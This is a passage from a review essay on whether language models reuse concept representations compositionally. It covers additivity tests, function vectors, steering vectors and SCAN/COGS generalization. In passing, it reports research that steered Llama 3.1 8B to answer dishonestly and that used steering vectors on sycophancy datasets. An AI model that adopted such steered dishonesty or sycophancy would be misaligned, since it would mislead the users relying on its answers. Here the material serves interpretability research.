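Combinations of concepts in language don't form such a neat grid, but researchers can still predict the vector for one combination from the vectors for others. Guo and colleagues applied their leave-one-out test to 2,458 sentences from dialogues, such as a request for an adventure film at a particular cinema. Each sentence is labeled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location and genre, and the dataset contains 90 different combinations. They predicted the average embedding for each combination from those of the other 89.

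| Source of the embeddings | Cosine with the true vector | Cosine with shuffled labels | True vector among the nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |
| BERT before training | 0.99 | 0.99 | 44% |
| BERT after 2 million steps | 0.95 | 0.91 | 48% |

For the first three models, shuffling the labels cut the success rate in the last column to between 4 and 5 per cent, so the additive predictions contain information. The cosines are a poor measure of how much information they contain. Llama's cosine is higher than Sentence-BERT's mainly because all of Llama's sentence vectors point in similar directions, and an untrained BERT has the highest cosine.

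The untrained network's 44 per cent is harder to dismiss, because it did almost as well on this measure as the same kind of network after two million training steps. Sentences that mention the same concepts tend to share words, and even a network with random weights produces similar outputs for similar inputs. Some of the apparent composition in the trained models may therefore be due to shared vocabulary.

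Guo and colleagues also report that additivity declines in the last layer of Sentence-BERT, where the cosine drops from 0.94 to 0.78. But the cosine for shuffled labels drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between the two grows from 0.11 to 0.29. Whether additivity declines therefore depends on whether one measures it by the cosine itself or by its margin over shuffled labels.

Single words were less additive. Guo and colleagues took 278 words built from a root and suffixes, such as "weightily", and tried to predict their vectors in word2vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.44. For film users, the cosine was 0.97 and the right group was nearest in 94 per cent of cases, but the method that produced those vectors itself scores users and films by adding vectors.

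Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested composition below the level of the word in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They collected 3,432 English words that six language models store as single tokens but that can also be split into two shorter tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They fed each word and its two pieces to each model separately, then added the vectors for the pieces. They used 2,745 of the words to find the rotation that best aligned these sums with the whole-word vectors. For the other 687, they checked whether each rotated sum was closest to the vector for the right word.

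Adding the pieces gave a better match than multiplying them or taking their difference, but the models showed three patterns across layers. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the match was good from the first layers to the last. In Qwen2.5 and Falcon, it was good in the early layers and then fell. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was moderate at the embedding layer, before any processing, and there was little match after that. Versions without instruction tuning showed the same three patterns, so the differences arise in pre-training. A result about additivity in Gemma is therefore weak evidence about Llama, even though the two models do similar things.

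The rotation makes this test more lenient than linear factorization. The test shows that the sums are arranged relative to one another much as the words are, but the sum for "limit" may still be far from the vector for "limit". The pieces are also often meaningless. Words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", matched better than words like "limit", but even those matched to some extent, which presumably reflects spelling more than meaning.

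When Peng and colleagues fed both pieces to a model together, the match improved everywhere, and Llama's became high in the middle layers. This improvement is only limited evidence of composition, because the vector at "mit" can then draw on "li" and may already represent the whole word before the vectors are added. In a separate test, a linear classifier used only the sums of separately processed pieces to distinguish words with meaningful parts from words without them. Its accuracy was over 80 per cent in every model, including Llama, against a baseline of about 56 per cent. A classifier can therefore recover this information from the sums even where the additive match is poor.

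Nested categories raise a different problem. Every mammal is an animal, so *mammal* and *animal* cannot vary independently as colour and shape can. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) predicted that, after a suitable rescaling of the space, the vector for *animal* would be perpendicular to the change from *animal* to *mammal*. They found this pattern for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. This suggests that a narrower concept is the broader one plus an independent refinement, which is a kind of reuse. But they estimated their vectors from the ones a model stores for its output words, which are the same in every context, so the result cannot show whether the refinement stays the same when the context changes.

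### When context moves each concept differently

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how context changes a concept's vector. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. A word's displacement is its vector in one of these five prompts minus its vector in the neutral one.

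Every word appears in every prompt, which allows a test of linear factorization. If the vector for *violin* in the prompt about feelings is a fixed violin vector plus a fixed prompt vector, subtracting its vector in the neutral prompt leaves only the difference between the two prompt vectors. This displacement should be exactly the same for every word. If a word's contribution instead changes with context, as in Smolensky's coffee example, the displacement should differ between words.

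Hu and colleagues found that displacements differ a great deal in direction and length. Across four models, the main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the total, and they conclude that no single vector captures what a context does. But that percentage describes variation around the average displacement, so it would be low even if all the displacements had a large part in common. The angle between a word's displacement and the average direction is more informative. The mean squared angle was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions. At these angles, the shared direction accounts for very roughly 40 to 60 per cent of a displacement's squared length, and the rest is particular to the word.

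The particular part varies with properties of the word. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.32. Concrete words moved in directions closer to the average than abstract words did, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. These correlations are reliable but modest, and most of the differences between words remain unexplained.

The pattern is also similar across models. Hu and colleagues held out a fifth of the words and measured how similarly each held-out word and each remaining word moved in Qwen2.5 7B. To predict a held-out word's displacement in another model, they averaged the remaining words' displacements in that model, weighted by these similarities. In Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and Gemma 2, the predictions matched the true displacements much better than predictions from shuffled weights did, both in relative length and in the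 part of the direction specific to each word. In a wider comparison across five families, models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have displacements more like those of Qwen2.5 32B (*r* = 0.78). Model size predicted this resemblance less well.

Such lawful displacement rules out reuse if reuse requires an identical violin vector in every context. But Evans asked for a common ability, and a rule that adjusts any concept to any context could supply one. Red hair, red wine and a red traffic light are different colours, so a network that shifted its vector for *red* to suit each case might have a better grasp of *red* than one that never shifted it.

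Agreement between models does not establish that there is such a rule. Language models learn from overlapping text, so they could share a table of separate displacements, just as two speakers who had memorised the same 100 sentences would agree perfectly. The transfer test doesn't exclude this, because its weights come from a model that has already processed the missing word in the new context.

A better test would use one model. Researchers could measure how similar words are in the neutral prompt only, then use those similarities to predict how a word's representation will move in a prompt where they have not yet observed it. If the predictions were right for most words and contexts, the displacement would follow from the concept and the context, as composition requires. If they failed, it would look more like the model had learned each pairing separately.

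The vector at "violin" encodes the violin but can also encode the earlier words of the prompt, so the experiment also leaves unclear which part of the encoding changed. Some of the displacement, perhaps most of the shared part, may encode that the sentence is about feelings without changing how the model represents violins.

### Parts found without labels

In all these studies the researchers chose the properties in advance, so they could have missed the parts that a network really uses. An algorithm can search for those parts instead, but *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) showed that the methods then in use often extracted directions that looked meaningful one at a time, but whose sums did not represent inputs with several of the properties well. In representations that did compose, directions for different attributes were roughly perpendicular,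 so Stein and colleagues designed a method that searches for groups of concepts in perpendicular subspaces. It found more compositional concepts than the alternatives on five datasets of images and text.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because they can learn a single latent for a combination that the network represents as a sum of parts. Suppose a network represents *red* and *circle* by perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a red circle by their sum. Training typically penalises the total strength of the autoencoder's active latents. With one latent for *red* and one for *circle*, the penalty for a red circle is 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same vector at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If red circles are common enough, training will favour this "red circle" latent.

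Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe a related effect in *A is for Absorption*. Some latents that seemed to detect words beginning with a certain letter failed to respond to particular words that did, because a more specific latent for the word carried the first-letter information instead. Treating the general latent as the model's representation of that letter would lead to the wrong conclusion that the representation disappears for those words. A latent that splits by context is therefore poor evidence that the network's representation splits too, and the autoencoder may also be the reason a latent works in every context.

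A deeper objection is that a network need not consist of such parts at all. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) makes this objection to the view that a network's whole activity breaks down into features that each have their own meaning. Decades earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example that illustrates the point, in which a programmer remarks that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is true and useful for predicting the program's play, but nothing in the program represents that aim. The tendency results from many rules about other things.

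A network might likewise apply a property correctly to every object it can represent, through processes that no single direction or latent captures. Fodor and Pylyshyn would reasonably ask what then explains the regularity. But Evans deliberately described thoughts in terms of shared abilities rather than shared symbols, so on his view, failing to find reusable parts would not by itself show that the network lacks the ability.

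## Whether adding a direction has the same effect everywhere

A direction that a probe can read may still have no effect on the model's output. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 concepts from a published list of labels for sparse-autoencoder latents, and had a language model write passages that did or did not express each one. They then used several methods to find directions for each concept in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used each direction to detect the concept in new passages and to steer the model towards it while the model followed unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low.

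Linear probes detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940 but scored 0.098 at steering. The difference between the average activations for passages with and without the concept was just as good at detection (0.942) and better at steering (0.239), but it scored far lower at steering than a prompt that asked for the concept in words (0.894). When Wu and colleagues chose sparse-autoencoder latents by how well they detected a concept instead of by their labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

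A probe can detect a property well and still steer badly. Suppose passages about bridges average (1, 1) on two numbers and other passages average (0, 0), but the second number also varies a great deal for unrelated reasons. The probe will then rely almost entirely on the first number. If the second number is what later layers use to produce text about bridges, adding the probe's weights changes almost nothing, while adding the difference in averages changes the output.

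### Activation patching and function vectors

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. For example, a model should complete the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" with "dirty". The prompt "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →" breaks the pattern of opposites, so "dirty" becomes less likely. A researcher runs the broken prompt but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the intact prompt. If "dirty" becomes more likely again, the head was carrying information about the task.

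Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to look for a general representation of such tasks. For each head *a*, they averaged its output over many intact prompts for a task, and inserted this average, *ā*, into runs on prompts with shuffled answers. The head's effect is the change in the probability of the right answer *y*:

effect(*a*) = *P*(*y* | spoiled prompt, *a* replaced by *ā*) − *P*(*y* | spoiled prompt)

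If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over tasks and prompts, then ranked the heads by this average. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they kept the top ten. The function vector for a task is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on that task's prompts.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" adds a task's vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Given a word and no examples, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5 per cent of the time across six tasks without the vector, and 57.5 per cent with it. Llama 2 70B rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The test used only words that the model got right when given ten examples, so these figures measure how often the vector brings out an ability the model already has.

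The vectors also worked in prompts unlike the ones they came from. When GPT-J continued a sentence such as "When I think of the word 'big', it usually means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent. The vector for translating single words into French sometimes made the model continue in French after the translated word, so its effect went beyond the task in the examples.

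Adding a function vector to different prompts sets off the same operation, but the output depends on the input word. The antonym vector should lead to "cold" after "hot" and to "small" after "big". Todd and colleagues found that the vector had little effect when they added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after that point have to carry out the operation. When they decoded the antonym vector directly with the model's output layer, they got words such as "wrong" and "negate". But a vector they built to match the top 100 of these words produced antonyms in only 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

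They then tested whether function vectors obey the parallelogram rule for additive representations. Given a list of countries, a model can copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of either. If the choice of item and the operation each contribute a fixed vector, then

*v*(last, capital) = *v*(last, copy) + *v*(first, capital) − *v*(first, copy)

Todd and colleagues built the fourth vector from the other three and compared it with one extracted from examples of the fourth task. The table shows GPT-J's percentage accuracy on eight tasks, all involving the last item in a list.

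| Task | Ten examples, no vector | Extracted vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its first letter as a capital | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise it | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Name its capital city | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Name the company that makes it | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Put it in the past tense | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Make it plural | 90 | 28 | 29 |
| Give its antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |
| Translate it into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |

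The summed vector did better than the extracted one on seven tasks, though only by a point on plurals, and on three tasks it did better than a prompt with ten examples. So the model can sometimes perform a combined task when researchers supply the parts separately. But if the four vectors formed an exact parallelogram, the last two columns would be nearly equal, and in one case the scores are 60 and 15. The vector for naming the last country's capital may be poor because the model is bad at that task even with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one part of a task selects a word and the other transforms it. But all eight tasks have that form, so the suggestion doesn't explain why composition works well for capital cities and not for French translation.

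In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested many more changes of wording, using twelve tasks, eight templates per task and six models. Each vector was the difference between the average activations for prompts with examples and prompts without them. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the antonym vector produced the right word in 73.8 per cent of cases with the template it came from and 74.4 per cent with the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3 to 65.6 per cent. Each figure is for the best layer and strength, which overstates how well the method works. Every template also contained a word that indicated the task, such as "opposite" or "capital", so the vector had less information about the task to supply.

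The angle between two templates' vectors barely predicted whether one would work in place of the other. After differences between tasks were accounted for, the cosine of that angle explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. If a study reports only that two vectors are nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular, we therefore still know little about the effect of swapping them.

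### Antonyms in three formats

Nadaf's templates all called for an open answer. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, also varied the kind of question. They tested seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. They presented each relation in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They gave two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in all.

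Opiełka and colleagues selected attention heads in two ways: activation patching, which gave function vectors as before, and representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For the second method, they calculated the cosine between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, and compared the results with an ideal table that has 1 where two prompts share a relation and 0 elsewhere. A head scores highly if its output for an English antonym question resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym question more than its output for an English plural question. They call the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

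Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice questions, while vectors for different relations in the same format had an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when the answer was a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, although some similarity within formats remained. Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept-vector heads because they grouped prompts by relation, so the grouping alone is weak evidence.

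They conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no linear component for "antonym" that the formats share, but the cosines do not establish this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a relation vector of length 1 and a format vector of length 3, all perpendicular to one another. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, and one relation in two formats has a cosine of 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. These values fit the reported pattern even though the relation vector is identical in both formats. To test for a shared component, researchers could subtract each format's average vector over all seven relations before comparing the vectors.

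The two methods picked out largely different heads, as Opiełka and colleagues claim. In each of the four models, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the two top-20 lists shared at most four. But Llama 3.1 8B has about a thousand heads, so two unrelated rankings would usually share none of their top 20 and about ten of their top 100. The actual rankings share 28 of their top 100, so in this model a head that drives the answers is also more likely than average to encode relations stably.

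To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers mixed examples of one relation with examples of translation into French. When the query "salty" followed a mix of antonyms and translations, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of a French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The researchers then added antonym vectors taken from each format. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

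| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector was slightly stronger when the formats matched. When they differed, it also carried over the format of the prompts it came from. This example is favourable because Opiełka and colleagues had tuned the strength and number of heads on antonym prompts. Across the other relations and models, the concept vectors were more consistent on average but had smaller effects.

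Their result for Spanish is the best evidence here that a vector for a relation, taken from one language, can work in another. In prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English, adding concept vectors from English questions made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The relation seems to have come from the vector and the language from the prompt.

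Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already active in the model but can't introduce one. Activation patching didn't identify the concept-vector heads, even when the researchers patched outputs from one format into another. The same experiment supports the idea that function vectors contain a part shared across formats. Patching a single head's output from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, although the function vectors for the two formats are nearly perpendicular. When the researchers patched from open-ended English prompts into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect was only 0.02.

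Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for the split. The concept-vector heads may recognise a relation that the function-vector heads then carry out, or they may be a backup that the model rarely needs. Silencing the concept-vector heads would help to distinguish these explanations. If they pass the relation on, the function vectors should get worse. If they are a backup, silencing them should make little difference while the main heads are working. Under either explanation, the most stable encoding of a relation is not the main cause of the model's answers in these tasks, and Evans's account requires a common cause.

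*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found that a concept vector could encode the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. This could happen if the model identified that a prompt asked for antonyms but hadn't learned the antonym of that particular word. The paper also found no such vector for "previous" or "next" that covered both familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and puzzles about the position of a symbol. So a model that has stable vectors for relations between words may not have them for more abstract relations.

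### How reliably steering changes behaviour

Traits such as sycophancy are a harder test for steering vectors than antonyms are, because a trait can appear in many ways. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows the trait. They computed each vector as the average difference between the activations for the two answers, and added it at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured success by steerability, the slope of a line fitted to the model's preference for the trait answer as the strength increases. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

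Steerability varied widely between questions. On several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect for almost half the questions. Part of the reason was whether the trait answer was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when extracting the vectors. Suppose the slope is 3 when the trait answer is A and −1 when it is B. The average of 1 looks like modest success, but the vector has its intended effect only when the trait answer is A. The vector's effect must depend on the label, because a constant preference for answering "A" would not change the slope.

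They also extracted vectors under a plain prompt and applied them when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the trait, and they tested cases where the system prompt and the user asked for opposite things. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before the prompt changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But it was weaker on average after the change, and it tended to transfer worse between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved differently. This is a practical problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

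Tan and colleagues found that steerability across datasets was similar in the two models (a correlation of 0.77) and inferred that it is mostly a property of the dataset. Later work casts doubt on this as a general rule. Nadaf cites a study of 36 models in which the reliability of function vectors varied substantially between model families. In Nadaf's own experiments, vectors for naming a word's category reached 90 per cent accuracy in Gemma 2 9B and 9 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Nadaf also found that steering almost never reduced a model's average accuracy on a task, but average accuracy can improve even when many individual answers get worse.

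The effect of adding a direction also depends on the steering strength. In the *AXBENCH* tests, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method, and in earlier layers it eventually made the concept less evident. A vector that seems not to transfer may therefore need a different strength in the new context.

### Adding two vectors at once

If properties have independent directions, a researcher should be able to add the directions for two properties and get both effects. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregate and conquer* that their method can do this in open-ended text. They train a nonlinear classifier for a concept at each layer and take the direction in which its predictions change most. To steer the model towards several concepts, they add a weighted sum of the directions at every layer. In one example, this made Llama 3.1 8B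 give dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. They write that the closest earlier studies had failed to steer with such combinations.

Examples like this show that a model can express two properties together, but to measure interference we need to compare four versions of each answer. Let *m* be a score for how Shakespearean the answer is. The style vector interacts with the dishonesty vector by the amount

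*m*(both) − *m*(style only) − *m*(dishonesty only) + *m*(neither)

The parallelogram rule can also be applied to the output. If the style score is 0 with neither vector, 4 with the style vector, 0 with the dishonesty vector and 1 with both, the interaction is −3, so the dishonesty vector has removed most of the style vector's effect. Researchers would also need a separate score for dishonesty, because one vector could suppress the other without losing any of its own effect.

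Some interference follows from geometry. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding both moves the activation 1.3 units along each, so each property changes more than intended. With a cosine of −0.3, the activation moves only 0.7 units along each. Perpendicular vectors don't interfere in this way, but their sum is still √2 times as long as either one, and a larger change to the activation can make the answer worse whatever its direction. Adding the style vector together with a random perpendicular vector of the same length as the dishonesty vector would show how much of the harm comes from length alone.

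### What a failure to steer shows

When a vector fails in a new context, the network may represent the property differently there, or adding a vector may be a poor way to change it. The most useful check is to extract a second vector in the new context and add it the same way. If the second vector works and the original does not, addition is not the problem. Tan and colleagues build this check into a measure called relative steerability, which divides the original vector's slope in the new context by the slope of a vector extracted there. A slope of 0.5 is low if the second vector's slope is 2, but not if it is 0.6. If neither vector works, the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the representation has changed.

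A property may have the same direction in both contexts even when only the local vector works, because the original vector may also contain something specific to its source. The multiple-choice antonym vector, for example, made Llama more likely to output a bracket. In the sum of relation and format described above, the relation vector is the same everywhere, but adding the whole function vector mostly changes the format. Researchers should therefore remove what all vectors from a context have in common and steer with the remainder. If that still fails while a local vector works, there is much stronger evidence that the representation is tied to its context.

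Poor results can also come from how researchers find the direction. In Wu and colleagues' tests, probes and average differences both change the model by adding a vector, but the average differences steer more than twice as well. A direction trained for both detection and steering with their own method did better still, scoring 0.543. The low score for probes is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a usable direction for the concept.

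Addition is crude in another way, because it moves every activation by the same amount, including activations that already have the property. A gentler intervention replaces only the part that lies along the direction. If *w* is a direction of length 1, *h* is the current activation and *s* is an activation from a case with the desired property, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*w·s* − *w·h*)*w*

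In the earlier example, adding the colour change for circles moved the blue square's first number from −0.5 to 2.5. Replacing that number with the red circle's value instead gives 2, which matches the real red square. Replacement keeps the activation within its usual range along *w*, though the new value may still be unusual in combination with the activation's other components.

The linear representation hypothesis predicts that adding a direction will work beyond prompts like those it came from. As Tan and colleagues point out, even a strongly curved relationship looks straight over a small enough region, so a vector that works only on prompts like its source is weak evidence for one global direction. Failures across contexts count against such a direction only once other explanations have been excluded. The multiple-choice results don't yet meet that condition, because nobody has separated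 the effect of the relation from that of the format. The reversals between answer labels are harder to explain as an effect of strength, since adding the same vector at the same strength helps with one label and hurts with the other. They could still come from a vector that mixes the trait with some feature of the options.

Similarly, if adding a direction produces the same behaviour in every context, that does not show that the network uses the direction when nobody is steering it. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produced the same behaviour, and Makelov and colleagues, who showed that steering can work through pathways that are normally dormant.

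## Whether geometry predicts success on new combinations

Steering experiments show what a vector does when researchers add it to a network, but the Generality Constraint concerns what a thinker can do unaided, including with combinations it has never met. If a network recombines properties by reusing directions, the arrangement of those directions might let researchers predict which new combinations it will get right.

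### The novelty problem

To test such predictions, researchers need combinations that are new to the network, but it is hard to show that a combination is new to a model trained on much of the web. Suppose a model correctly gives the birth year of the author of *1984*. It may have identified the author and then recalled his birth year, or it may have learned a direct association between the book and the year, since many web pages mention both. Searching the training data for the exact question wouldn't rule out a direct association, because the model could have learned it from a paraphrase or translation. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers seldom publish their training data, and that counting every relevant combination in so much text would be very expensive.

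Small models avoid this problem. Researchers can invent a miniature language, train a network from scratch on some of its sentences, and test the network on the rest, which are certain to be new to it. But the network has learned only the miniature language, so the results may not apply to large models.

The best-known language of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Its commands combine a few words such as "jump", "walk", "left" and "twice", and the network must translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice" should produce two jumps, and "walk left" should produce a left turn followed by a step.

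Some new combinations are harder than others. Lexical generalization means using a known word in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. For example, a network trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" might have to interpret "jump twice". Structural generalization means using a structure absent from the training data, such as a clause nested more deeply than any in training. Evans's two series of thoughts require only lexical generalization, because every sentence in them joins one name to one predicate.

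### Near-perfect and near-zero scores

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. The best network got more than 99 per cent of commands right when a random fifth were withheld for testing. When "jump" appeared in training only as a command by itself, the networks got about 1 per cent of the longer commands containing it right. They scored about 90 per cent in a similar test with "turn left", probably because they had already learned to produce the left-turn action for commands like "walk left". A high score on randomly withheld commands is therefore weak evidence of how well a network can handle a word it has seen in only one context.

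Kim and Linzen's 2020 COGS benchmark tested networks on translating English sentences into logical formulas. The networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of familiar kinds, but 16 to 35 per cent on new combinations and close to zero on new structures.

Later work traced part of these failures to the tests and the training methods. In 2021, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35 to 81 per cent with changes such as longer training and different scaling of the word embeddings. In *ReCOGS* (2023), Wu, Manning and Potts showed that the near-zero scores on new structures came partly from the notation. COGS numbers its variables by the position of words in the sentence, so longer sentences require numbers that the network rarely produced in training. When they rewrote the formulas in an equivalent notation, ordinary networks began to succeed. A low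 score for exact answers can therefore reflect both the required form of the answer and the network's grasp of the sentence.

### Training a network to recombine

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small tasks. Each task has its own made-up words and rules, a few worked examples and some new phrases to interpret. Because the meanings of the words change from task to task, the network has to work them out from the examples, rather than memorise them, and apply them to the new phrases.

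On one such task, people answered correctly about 81 per cent of the time and the network about 82 per cent, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. On SCAN and COGS, the network's error rate was below 1 per cent for lexical generalization, including the "jump" test, but 100 per cent for longer outputs and new sentence structures.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Willig and colleagues criticised these claims, arguing that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning, and that no neural network has yet learned human-like systematic compositionality. The results on new structures support their first point. Lake and Baroni varied the meanings of words during training, and the network learned to recombine words but not structures.

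The method partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, who asked why a network should be systematic at all. This network is systematic about words because every training task rewarded it for being so. Fodor and McLaughlin would reply that the choice of tasks explains this, not the kind of machine, since the same network could have learned an unsystematic language just as well.

### A score for interference

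These benchmarks measure success without examining activations. Lu and colleagues try to connect the two by proposing that a network fails on a combination when the directions for its parts are too close together, so that each interferes with reading the other. They try to predict individual mistakes, whereas Uselis and colleagues prove that a strict kind of success requires perpendicular directions.

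Overlap alone need not cause mistakes. If a network stores features in superposition but few are active at once, an ideal decoder can recover their strengths exactly, even from directions that are far from perpendicular. Lu and colleagues argue that real networks are noisy and decode imperfectly, and that overlap then matters. Two directions of length 1 show why. If the angle between them is *θ* and noise of length *ε* disturbs the activation, a decoder that would be perfect without noise can get the two strengths wrong by up to

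*ε* / √(1 − |cos *θ*|)

At 90 degrees the largest error is *ε*. At 60 degrees it is 1.41*ε*, and at 10 degrees it is about 8*ε*.

Their interference score summarises the overlap among all *n* directions relevant to a combination:

interference = maxᵢ (1/*n*) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*)|

For each direction, we add up its absolute cosines with all the other directions and divide by *n*, the number of directions. The score is the largest of these values. Two perpendicular directions score 0, and two directions at 60 degrees, which have a cosine of 0.5, score 0.25.

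The score divides by *n* although there are only *n* − 1 other directions, so it is not quite an average. Three directions at 60 degrees to one another score 0.33, and ten would score 0.45. Longer combinations therefore score higher even when the angles are the same. They are usually harder too, so the score could predict failure partly because it rises with the number of parts.

### Small models trained on SCAN

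Lu and colleagues trained small transformers on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 80 per cent of the distinct commands in SCAN's training set, keeping the total at 100,000 training examples. Their residual streams had 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. With 4 per cent coverage, the smallest model got 17 per cent of the test commands right, and the others got 70 to 79 per cent. With 80 per cent coverage, every model got at least 96 per cent right.

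The researchers found a direction for "jump" by averaging the residual stream at that word over the training commands that contained it. They then calculated an interference score for each test command from the directions for its words, and ranked the commands from highest to lowest.

They judged each ranking by its precision and recall. If we flag the commands above some cut-off as likely failures, precision is the share of flagged commands that the model gets wrong, and recall is the share of all its failures that we flagged. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall across all cut-offs. A random ranking has an expected area equal to the failure rate, and a perfect ranking has an area of 1.

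In all 11 settings where they report this area, ranking by interference did better than ranking at random, though often only slightly. With 12 dimensions and 4 per cent coverage, the area was 0.459 against a failure rate of 0.297. With 8 dimensions and 8 per cent coverage, it was 0.572 against 0.532. They left out settings with too few failures for a reliable estimate. They also left out the smallest model at 64 and 80 per cent coverage, although it failed more often there than several of the models they included.

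The pattern generally held among commands with the same number of parts, so the score measures more than the number of parts. It was weakest for two-word commands, where many mistakes involved jumping three times for "jump twice", apparently because the model confused "twice" with "thrice". The score misses this kind of mistake because it compares only the words in the command, and "thrice" is not among them.

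Because the training data were fully known, Lu and colleagues could also test whether the frequency of words or word pairs explained the results. Interference correlated more strongly with correctness than either frequency measure did in 11 of 13 settings. But all the correlations were weak. The strongest, −0.28, corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation in correctness.

Lu and colleagues also compared 75 models that differed only in their random starting points. If a model's particular geometry causes its mistakes, its own interference scores should predict them better than another model's scores do. For each model, they ranked all 75 sets of scores from the worst predictor to the best. The model's own set ranked 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance, a statistically significant but small difference. Most of the scores' predictive power must therefore come from something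 the models share, presumably the task and the data.

These experiments test mild novelty. Lu and colleagues withheld whole commands from training but, unlike the "jump" test, did not restrict any word to a single context. A new command could also share most of its phrases with commands in the training set.

### Questions and languages

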